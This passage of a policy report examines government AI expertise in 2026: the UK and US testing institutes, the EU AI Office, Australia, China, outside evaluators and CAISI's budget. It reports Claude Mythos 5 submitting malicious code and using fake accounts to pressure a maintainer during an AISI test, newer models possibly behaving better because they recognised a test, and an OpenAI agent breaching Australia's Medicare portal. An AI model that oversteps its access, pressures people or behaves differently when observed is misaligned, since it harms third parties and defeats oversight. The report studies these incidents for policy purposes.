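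In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million but did not say over what period. Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60 per cent. The Treasury also promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits for it, so their contribution could be worth twice the government's when valued at the companies' own prices.

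### What the tests have found

Some of AISI's most useful work measures how fast models are improving. According to a summary of the institute's December 2025 trends report by DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. A model also completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025. The length of some hacking tasks that models could finish without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. An official who knew this in December should have been less surprised by Mythos in April, although controlled tests cannot show how a model would perform against a defended network.

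The AI Security Institute has also estimated how long dangerous abilities take to spread. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Officials in the invented virus case needed an estimate like this. But this one applies only to hacking, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

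AISI looks for ways round the safeguards on AI models before companies release them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

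This is good evidence that AISI does useful work, but weaker evidence that CAISI does not. The companies decide which findings to publish, some of CAISI's work may be classified, and since June CAISI has been under orders not to publish its evaluations. Other governments also benefit from AISI's work. Evaluators in the United States and several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests.

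### Seventeen days without assured access

Even before 2026, British legislators worried about AISI's dependence on the companies' goodwill. Computer Weekly reported that a parliamentary committee was concerned that AISI could not test some models before release, despite companies' promises at Britain's 2023 AI summit.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated reason was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so AISI's access may already have been weakening.

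By 11 October the administration had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without assured access. That is most of the three weeks in which the developer in the invented virus case planned to release its model.

A British law requiring access would strengthen AISI's position with companies that want to sell in Britain. It would not settle a dispute with the US government, because an American company under US orders to withhold a model could delay the British release rather than give AISI access. The United States can also inform Britain directly, as it did over the cryptography findings, but the US government then decides what Britain learns.

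### AISI's own incident

In July 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

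Even the best-staffed government testing office can cause the kind of accident it is supposed to help prevent. Evaluators have good reasons to turn off a model's safeguards, since they want to know what the model could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. Leaving the model connected to the internet as well removed another barrier between it and other people's property.

AISI then replayed the scenario to find out what had gone wrong. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they recognised the test.

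A public investigation within about three months is a good example of incident response. But AISI was investigating its own test, and an independent body could have asked more freely why internet access was enabled.

### A warning reaches the prime minister

AISI's link to the prime minister's office had a visible result in November, when its directors wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though they said they were "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their view that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

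Burnham had the letter published and described it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Cabinet committee gives Britain a named group of ministers who could decide what to do about a dangerous model, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it can decide quickly.

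Burnham's main proposal is an international "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. Its four principles are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept away from bad actors. The G20 leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

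### What Parliament wants

Two parliamentary committees have asked for changes to British law, for different reasons. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), citing harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition used without consent. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with power to enforce the rules, according to its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A law designed to address these harms might do little about an unreleased model that can help someone grow a virus.

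The other committee looked directly at frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. Britain has no agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk, no statutory power to obtain a model, no compulsory reporting of AI incidents and no adequate power to halt a release. Companies also face too few controls on how they use models internally before release. An AISI evaluator could therefore find a serious danger and be unable to report it to anyone with the authority to stop the company.

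The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked to become a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help companies develop better practices and says AISI is not seeking to impose requirements. This may keep companies cooperative. A separate regulator could use AISI's findings, so AISI would not have to punish the companies it tests.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The argument for this order is that most frontier developers are in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. But Britain could address several of the gaps the committee identified, such as the reporting of incidents that affect people in Britain, without an international agreement.

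Members of Parliament can at least question experts in public. On one day in October, the business committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI companies, and finally AISI and senior officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Members could therefore question each group about what the previous one had claimed.

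### The attack on the pensions ministry

In late November a cyberattack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. He also said Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

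The government responded by ordering an investigation, a review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. These steps are sensible, but the government had been tracking AI's hacking ability since 2023 and could have checked its departments earlier. AISI could use its tests to tell ministers that attacks would get easier, but another part of government had to repair old computer systems.

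A bill before Parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It does not yet cover government services, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should. It also would not require an AI company to report that its model had escaped a test, because the reporting rules apply to attacks on the organisations the bill covers.

### The European Union's AI Office

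The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the Act as passed, from August 2026 the Commission could demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It could also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. There is little public evidence yet of how the Commission would use these powers in an emergency.

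The law may also miss some important cases. It mainly covers models that companies offer on the European market, so a company's duties to the AI Office are less clear for a model it uses only internally in California.

The AI Office has few resources for the powers it holds. Its starting budget was €46 million, less than half of AISI's, although the office covers 27 countries. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only one of its six units was devoted to AI safety. Negele and colleagues say the office's pay scales and hiring process make it hard to recruit technical experts quickly.

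The office also has no mandate for defence or national security, which member states handle. If it learned that a model could help an amateur make a virus, it could act against the company. But national governments would have to judge the intelligence about who might use the model and prepare their police and hospitals.

EU governments vary widely in how prepared they are. In 2025 France was the only member state with an AI safety institute, a partnership of existing bodies that its national security secretariat and economics ministry jointly supervise. The institute can work on national security, but critics say its budget is less stable than AISI's and that its member bodies may compete. Germany had AI units in its chancellery and several ministries but no equivalent institute, and it had made no concerted effort to recruit leading AI researchers into government.

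### Europe's readiness for AGI

Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe is not adequately prepared for AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They first published the paper with RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, in December 2025 and reissued it with the same content in May 2026. Its evidence therefore ends before Mythos and before the Commission's main powers took effect.

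They judge readiness by whether governments understand frontier AI, whether Europe has a strong position in the industry, and whether its policies fit together. Industry position matters because a government with no frontier developer at home has fewer local experts to hire and less influence in a crisis. The best European models were six to 12 months behind the leading ones. Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 75 per cent in the United States and 14 per cent in China, though the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputers.

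Europe's leaders seem to feel a sense of urgency about AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, though she had once thought this would happen around 2050. Negele and colleagues argue that governments mainly need political will to understand AI better, since Europe trains plenty of experts. But many of the Germans who could do this work are in Silicon Valley or at other countries' institutes, so governments would need the political will to bring them back.

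The paper's main recommendation is that von der Leyen commission another report, on how Europe should prepare for AGI. A report could help 27 governments agree on who does what. But it would take months, and most of the staffing shortcomings are already known.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

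Once the government knew about the intrusion, it could do a good deal without frontier AI expertise. It controls the portal, so it could close the security hole, examine records of who had used the system and check whether health data had leaked. It could also demand an explanation and propose new laws. But for about three months, Australian officials had no chance to decide whether the same agent put other government systems at risk. It is unclear whether anyone running the portal noticed the intrusion in June.

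Pre-deployment testing might not have helped. Testers examine a model for a few weeks and may never see what a particular agent does later. Even AISI, which had years of access to frontier models, would have depended on OpenAI to report an intrusion like this one. Better monitoring of the portal and a legal duty to report incidents quickly would have been more useful.

Australia could require companies that do business there to report incidents. Enforcing this would be harder, since regulators cannot easily punish a failure to report an incident they never hear about. Canada would face the same difficulty in getting the early warning that participants in the Ottawa workshop wanted.

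### What is known about China

China's top leaders have received technical advice on AI. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Outsiders cannot tell from this report how well the Politburo understands frontier models, or whether advisers feel free to bring it bad news.

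China's revised national emergency response plan, published in February 2025, also includes AI safety among the risks that officials should address. There is little public evidence that Chinese agencies have rehearsed an emergency caused by a frontier model, though they may have done so in secret, as the United States did under Jake Sullivan.

Chinese regulators have more experience of controlling releases. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must assess and register many AI services before offering them to the public. Officials can therefore delay a launch in a way that AISI and CAISI cannot. But the assessments have focused on prohibited content, including political content, and a model that avoids forbidden political topics can still be good at hacking. The rules also exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the Chinese public.

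China presented its counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes it as a network of existing universities and research bodies that mainly represents China in international discussions. Some of its members test models themselves, so the association's size is a poor measure of China's expertise.

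Negele and colleagues credit China with centralised decision-making, which could help it act quickly once leaders agree there is an emergency. But the same system could delay the first warning if local officials or companies are afraid to report a failure. Chinese developers also release many of their most capable models as open weights, which even Chinese regulators cannot recall.

### How the governments compare

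| Government | Known staff | Access to models before release | Legal authority | Response to real events in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 to 30 at CAISI; others unknown | Voluntary agreements | No general power to require testing; used export controls in June | Quick warnings to banks; disputed shutdown of Fable 5 |
| Britain | More than 100 technical staff at AISI | Voluntary; interrupted in September | No power to require access or stop a release | Investigated AISI's own incident; ordered reviews after the attack on the pensions ministry |
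| European Union | More than 125 at the AI Office in 2025, in all professions | Commission can demand information and evaluate models on the market | Can restrict models and fine companies | Little public evidence |
| Australia | No comparable figure | No assured early access | New rules under discussion | Learned of the Medicare breach about three months late |
| China | No comparable figure | Registration before many public launches | Can delay or block public services | Little public evidence |

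The staff figures count different people. AISI's total covers only technical staff, CAISI's covers all staff, and the AI Office's includes officials who work on health and robotics. All three leave out experts in intelligence agencies, who may be the best informed. The budgets are also hard to compare, because the AI Office's €46 million was a starting budget and AISI's £66 million is annual.

Britain is better placed than the United States to understand a new model, if the company lets AISI see it. The European Union has a stronger right to demand answers but fewer people who can judge them. Neither Britain nor the EU has yet had to use its advantage in a decision as urgent as the American one on Fable 5.

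## Could present arrangements be good enough?

A tiny testing office and a largely voluntary system of disclosure are dangerous only if AI forces decisions that ordinary institutions cannot handle. Several scholars doubt it will. Others accept the danger but think more AI experts in government would do little to reduce it.

### Slow institutions and fast attackers

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They think AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that a new capability changes a hospital or a ministry only after people reorganise their work and rewrite the rules. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years.

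The title of Kapoor and colleagues' paper refers to a chart that sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and many defenders of existing professions only the obstacles.

Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. If they are right, agencies might have years to hire, learn and write rules. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could download these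 tools for free, but defenders had better access to their own systems and often got more out of the tools.

Kapoor and colleagues say institutions need "serious reforms" and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, so anyone who cites their work to defend present arrangements goes further than they do.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped make the argument from slow change, also offer the best reply to it. They concede that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital under attack needs a budget, a contractor and a night when it can switch its systems off. Slow organisations are therefore part of the danger. CISA waited about two months for full access to Mythos Preview. AISI found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking.

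Earlier transitions also caused damage. When self-spreading malicious software was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

Another part of the argument is that AI still does some tasks badly. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written. This is some evidence against AI soon automating AI research, but it is less reassuring about security. Success at hacking is easy to check, because an intrusion either works or fails.

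The argument from slow change would look much stronger if open-weight models matched Mythos and successful attacks on hospitals and utilities did not rise over the following year.

### The limits of military genius

Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even real AGI would change war less than many people fear. Weisiger is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, whose Perry World House published the article. The article examines what a country could do with AGI, not when AGI will arrive, and concludes that both the military advantages and the advantage of getting there first would be real but easy to exaggerate.

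AGI could make better decisions than human commanders, but even a perfect strategist would often lose because opponents in war try to be unpredictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies, who could have encircled the attacking army if they had seen through the deception sooner. AGI might have identified Germany's plan as the best available, but the plan could still have failed. A clever plan also does not get an army through a well-prepared defence, in which troops disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time, without heavy losses.

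AGI could also make decisions faster, for instance when directing drone swarms to overwhelm local defences. Weisiger replies that every innovation leads to countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. An army that relied on AI would keep losing machines, so it could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them. Nuclear weapons would still protect the states that have them, as long as hiding them is easier than finding them. And a battlefield victory might not achieve its political purpose. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than military weakness.

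If Weisiger is right, two of Mitre's five problems would be less urgent: a decisive new weapon and the instability caused by racing to get one. The Pentagon's case for moving quickly would also be weaker.

Weisiger's premises have held up unevenly since 2025. Weisiger argues that cyberspace is the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform humans significantly, but that AGI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap, the physical separation of a network from all others. Nothing made public in 2026 contradicts this. But the AI intrusions of summer 2026 showed that operators can be wrong about how isolated a system is. Many other important systems, such as those of banks and benefits offices, cannot have an air gap because they have to serve people online.

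Weisiger also predicted that military AGI would have blind spots an enemy could exploit. Anthropic's models discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real, which supports this prediction. A weapon with blind spots also endangers its owner, who needs skilled testers to find them before an enemy does.

Whether the premise about countermeasures holds depends on how long they take. Anthropic gave defenders Mythos before the public got a model of the same class, and NIST had published replacement cryptography two years before anyone announced the December findings. Defenders would have less time to respond to a new virus.

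No public event in 2026 tested the claim about nuclear deterrence. James Fearon supports it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), arguing that an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions and that the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. But Fearon also warns that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Weisiger's argument hardly applies to this danger, because it concerns wars between states, and a nuclear arsenal does not deter anonymous amateurs.

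Another contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Weisiger accepts a version of this, writing that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. The reassuring conclusion therefore holds only if leaders have advisers who can recognise such claims, which takes some of the expertise governments lack.

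### Preparing without a forecast of AGI

Some sceptics think AGI is the wrong thing to plan for. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions of it are "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes disputes over the scientific standing of claims about AGI, and even over what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. A few practitioners in IST's survey also rejected the concept. A plan triggered by the arrival of AGI might never take effect, because officials could not agree that AGI had arrived.

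The alternative is general resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and that a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat a policy of restricting them.

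Their proposals include rewards for people who report software flaws, and AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids. For biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would hinder attackers whether they learned the method from a textbook or from a model.

Jackson makes a similar case from the study of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, however good the safety devices are. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems, so Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become normal. Most would fall well short of a national catastrophe, but the losses could add up. A country that reached advanced AI second but lost less in recovering from accidents might end up ahead of the country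 that got there first. Jackson's four scenarios are hypothetical, so they show that this could happen but not how likely it is.

Uncertainty about AGI is a good reason to invest in measures that work in many futures, but not to ignore the worst ones. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that nobody knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible, but argues that policymakers must still take precautions.

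Much useful work requires no knowledge of frontier AI. A hospital can install updates, keep backups and practise working on paper. Epidemiologists can trace an outbreak that an AI model helped to cause without knowing how the model was trained.

Officials need frontier expertise, not just skill in crisis management, to decide how much danger a particular model adds, and how soon, as in the invented virus case and the dispute over Fable 5. Investigators need the same expertise after an agent escapes, when they have to read its records and work out why it acted as it did.

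The argument for spending most of the money on resilience is persuasive, but it does not show that present arrangements are good enough, since Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming".

### Can outside evaluators do the government's job?

Governments may not need many experts of their own if private experts can inspect AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update. That is almost five times CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026, though the commitments may cover several years of work.

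Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in Anthropic. A Ukrainian-language article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

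METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Since June, CAISI has been under orders not to publish this kind of independent judgement.

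METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of present arrangements. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said it did to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also says its researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about what the evidence means.

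OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes one of Apollo's terms, which bars its team from publishing what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

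Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms with unusual openness. Starting in early December, Transluce staff will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI.

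Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but welcomes it because OpenAI granted the access voluntarily.

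These evaluators cannot replace a government office, even though they may soon understand some unreleased models better than any such office does. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. Private evaluators also lack the weapons secrets and intelligence about foreign attackers needed to judge some dangers, and the America First Policy Institute argues that only the government can do some national security work. The institute also wants officials to watch where AI is heading. It thinks a small office that tracked the growth of computing power could have foreseen AI's electricity shortage years earlier.

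The companies can also narrow or end the access. CNAS (2025) expected voluntary sharing with the government to become less adequate as companies had more to lose from being open, and the same pressure could affect private evaluators. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the published terms do not mention giving them to the government. A rule requiring unredacted findings to be sent to cleared officials would make these programmes much more useful to the state. CAISI would then need people who could understand the findings.

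### Expertise, authority or political will

More experts would change little if nobody had to act on their advice. CAISI's evaluations of Fable 5 appear to have had little influence on the export controls, and AISI cannot stop a model's release.

Kapoor and Narayanan trace the problem to the political system itself. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to work together. They think American government has become bad at this after "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". When they wrote, the June executive order was still a rumour, and even transparency and auditing, which both sides of the AI debate support, had produced no concrete federal action. Presidents therefore turn to measures they can take alone. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people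 who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process. The controls on Fable 5 a few weeks later arguably met all three criteria.

But Fable also shows what can go wrong when officials have power without enough expertise. The European Union has strong powers but few specialists, so it could repeat the mistake. Expertise can also create political will, as the letter from AISI's directors to the British prime minister seems to have done.

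In 2025, CNAS made recommendations on both expertise and authority. It asked Congress to fund CAISI properly and the White House to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Addressing both shortages is sensible while nobody knows which matters more.

| What to look for | If expertise is the main constraint | If authority is | If political will is |
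|---|---|---|---|
| Records of a bad decision | Officials had no sound assessment | Officials had one but no power to act on it | Officials had the assessment and the power but did not use them |
| CAISI doubles its staff but gets no new powers | Its findings start to change decisions | Its findings improve, but companies can still refuse to act | Its findings improve, but senior officials ignore them |
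| Congress lets CAISI require tests but adds no staff | Tests are late or miss dangers | CAISI finds dangers in models that companies would have withheld | CAISI rarely uses the power |

The events of 2026 did not all have the same cause. No law is known to have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report their agents' intrusions promptly to a federal AI office, and hiring more evaluators would not have changed that. The order that stopped CAISI from publishing was a political choice, and it silenced experts the government already had. In the Fable case, officials were willing to act and had a legal tool, though a disputed one, so the quality of their evidence mattered most. If CAISI gave Lutnick a sound assessment before 12 June and he set it aside, Fable was a failure of judgement at the top. If CAISI lacked the time or staff to produce one, the case for hiring is much stronger.

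## How could government build lasting expertise?

If CAISI lacked the staff to give Lutnick a sound assessment of Fable 5, the obvious remedy is money to hire more people. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to play a minimal role and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026.

### How the estimate reaches $84 million

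The institute estimates that each technical employee would cost roughly $350,000 a year. It starts with $195,200, the top General Schedule salary in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, equipment and administration. The multiplier is based on NIST, which spends about 1.78 times as much on its internal operations as on salaries alone.

It then estimates what four areas of work would cost: $3.5 million to bring frontier AI experts into government, $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, $13.7 million to monitor AI and run the tests, and $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and foreign partners. The total is $52 million, enough for about 148 posts. The rest of the estimate consists of ratios and percentages.

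| Step | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Four areas of work | $3.5m + $24.6m + $13.7m + $10.2m | $52m |
| Support staff | One for every six to ten technical staff | $57m to $61m |
| Other overheads | Add 10 per cent | $63m to $67m |
| Contracts, grants and computing | Add 10 per cent and 8 per cent | $74m to $79m |

The total calculated from the published ratios is therefore a little under $84 million. The institute describes its total as "up to" that amount, and its detailed spreadsheet may include more managers and support staff.

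The number of posts matters most, because nearly everything else depends on it. Ten more technical employees would add about $5 million, including their share of other costs. The institute chose its staffing numbers after talking to people at leading evaluation organisations and comparing the numbers with staffing at bodies such as AISI. These people know the work, but specialists may overestimate how many staff their own field needs.

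The 1.8 multiplier matters nearly as much. Lowering it to 1.5 would cut the total from $84 million to $70 million. The institute's 1.8 figure comes from NIST's laboratories, and an office of programmers may cost less to run than one of physicists. But CAISI's salaries may have to rise. The institute admits that using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. Paying the 148 technical staff $50,000 more each would add about $7 million in salaries alone.

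Only $5 million to $6 million goes to computing. That could be too little, because finding the limits of what a model can do takes many attempts with different scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If so, CAISI might have to rely on offers of computing power like Anthropic's.

The institute also expects the tests to last "many years" before they need major updates, so that the staff who build them can move on to other work. Public tests have become outdated much faster. Egan and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 36 per cent on a PhD-level test in 2023, another OpenAI model beat human experts the next year with 77 per cent, and GPT-5 reached 85 per cent in 2025. A secret test of weapons knowledge might last longer, because models could not learn the answers from the internet. But once every new model passes it, CAISI will need a harder one, so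 much of the $24.6 million is probably a permanent cost.

By the same calculation, $26 million would support about 57 people, roughly twice CAISI's current staff. They could test new American and foreign models for the main dangers and write basic standards. They would not have time to add AI incidents to the industry's response standards, and leaving that work out looks like a poor way to save money after the intrusions of summer 2026.

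The institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of its budget as Britain does. This comparison is not very useful, because a large country doesn't need ten times as many people as a small one to test the same model.

### The sums on offer

The administration's request for 2027 comes close to the institute's minimal version. It consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Egan and colleagues recommended $59.2 million in November 2025. Both proposals predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

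The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would authorise $20 million a year. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large AI developers.

| Source of the figure | Dollars a year |
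|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | Up to 10 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | 20 million |
| Institute for Progress, minimal role | 26 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 | 27 million |
| Egan and colleagues | 59.2 million |
| Institute for Progress, all tasks | 84 million |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | 100 million, plus fees |

The Commerce Department could also act without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the institute says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70 per cent of it. The whole $84 million would take about a tenth of that discretionary money. The department has another fund for one-off investments, usually worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

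But NIST may soon have less to share. A House spending bill would cut its budget by $160 million, to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Laboratory directors who are losing staff would have good reason to resist transferring more of them to CAISI.

### Writing CAISI into law

CAISI exists because successive commerce secretaries have wanted it to. A law establishing CAISI would make it harder to abolish, and researchers might be more willing to join an office they expected to last.

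The AI Security and Innovation Act would also give CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Senior officials could then no longer leave CAISI out of a decision like the one on Fable, though they would not have to follow its advice. The director could publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", which would make an order like the one in June 2026 harder to justify.

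The protection is limited because the commerce secretary would appoint the director and the bill sets no fixed term, so it would not have protected Collin Burns. A director who could lose the job at any time might also hesitate to publish something the White House disliked. The law would expire after five years, a short time for someone deciding whether to leave a well-paid career.

Under its confidentiality rules, CAISI could not publish what a company told it without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company's related activity. That might reassure lawyers like those who advised one developer against cooperating on weapons tests. But if a company's own data showed that its model could help an amateur grow a virus, the government might be unable to use the best evidence it had to restrict the model.

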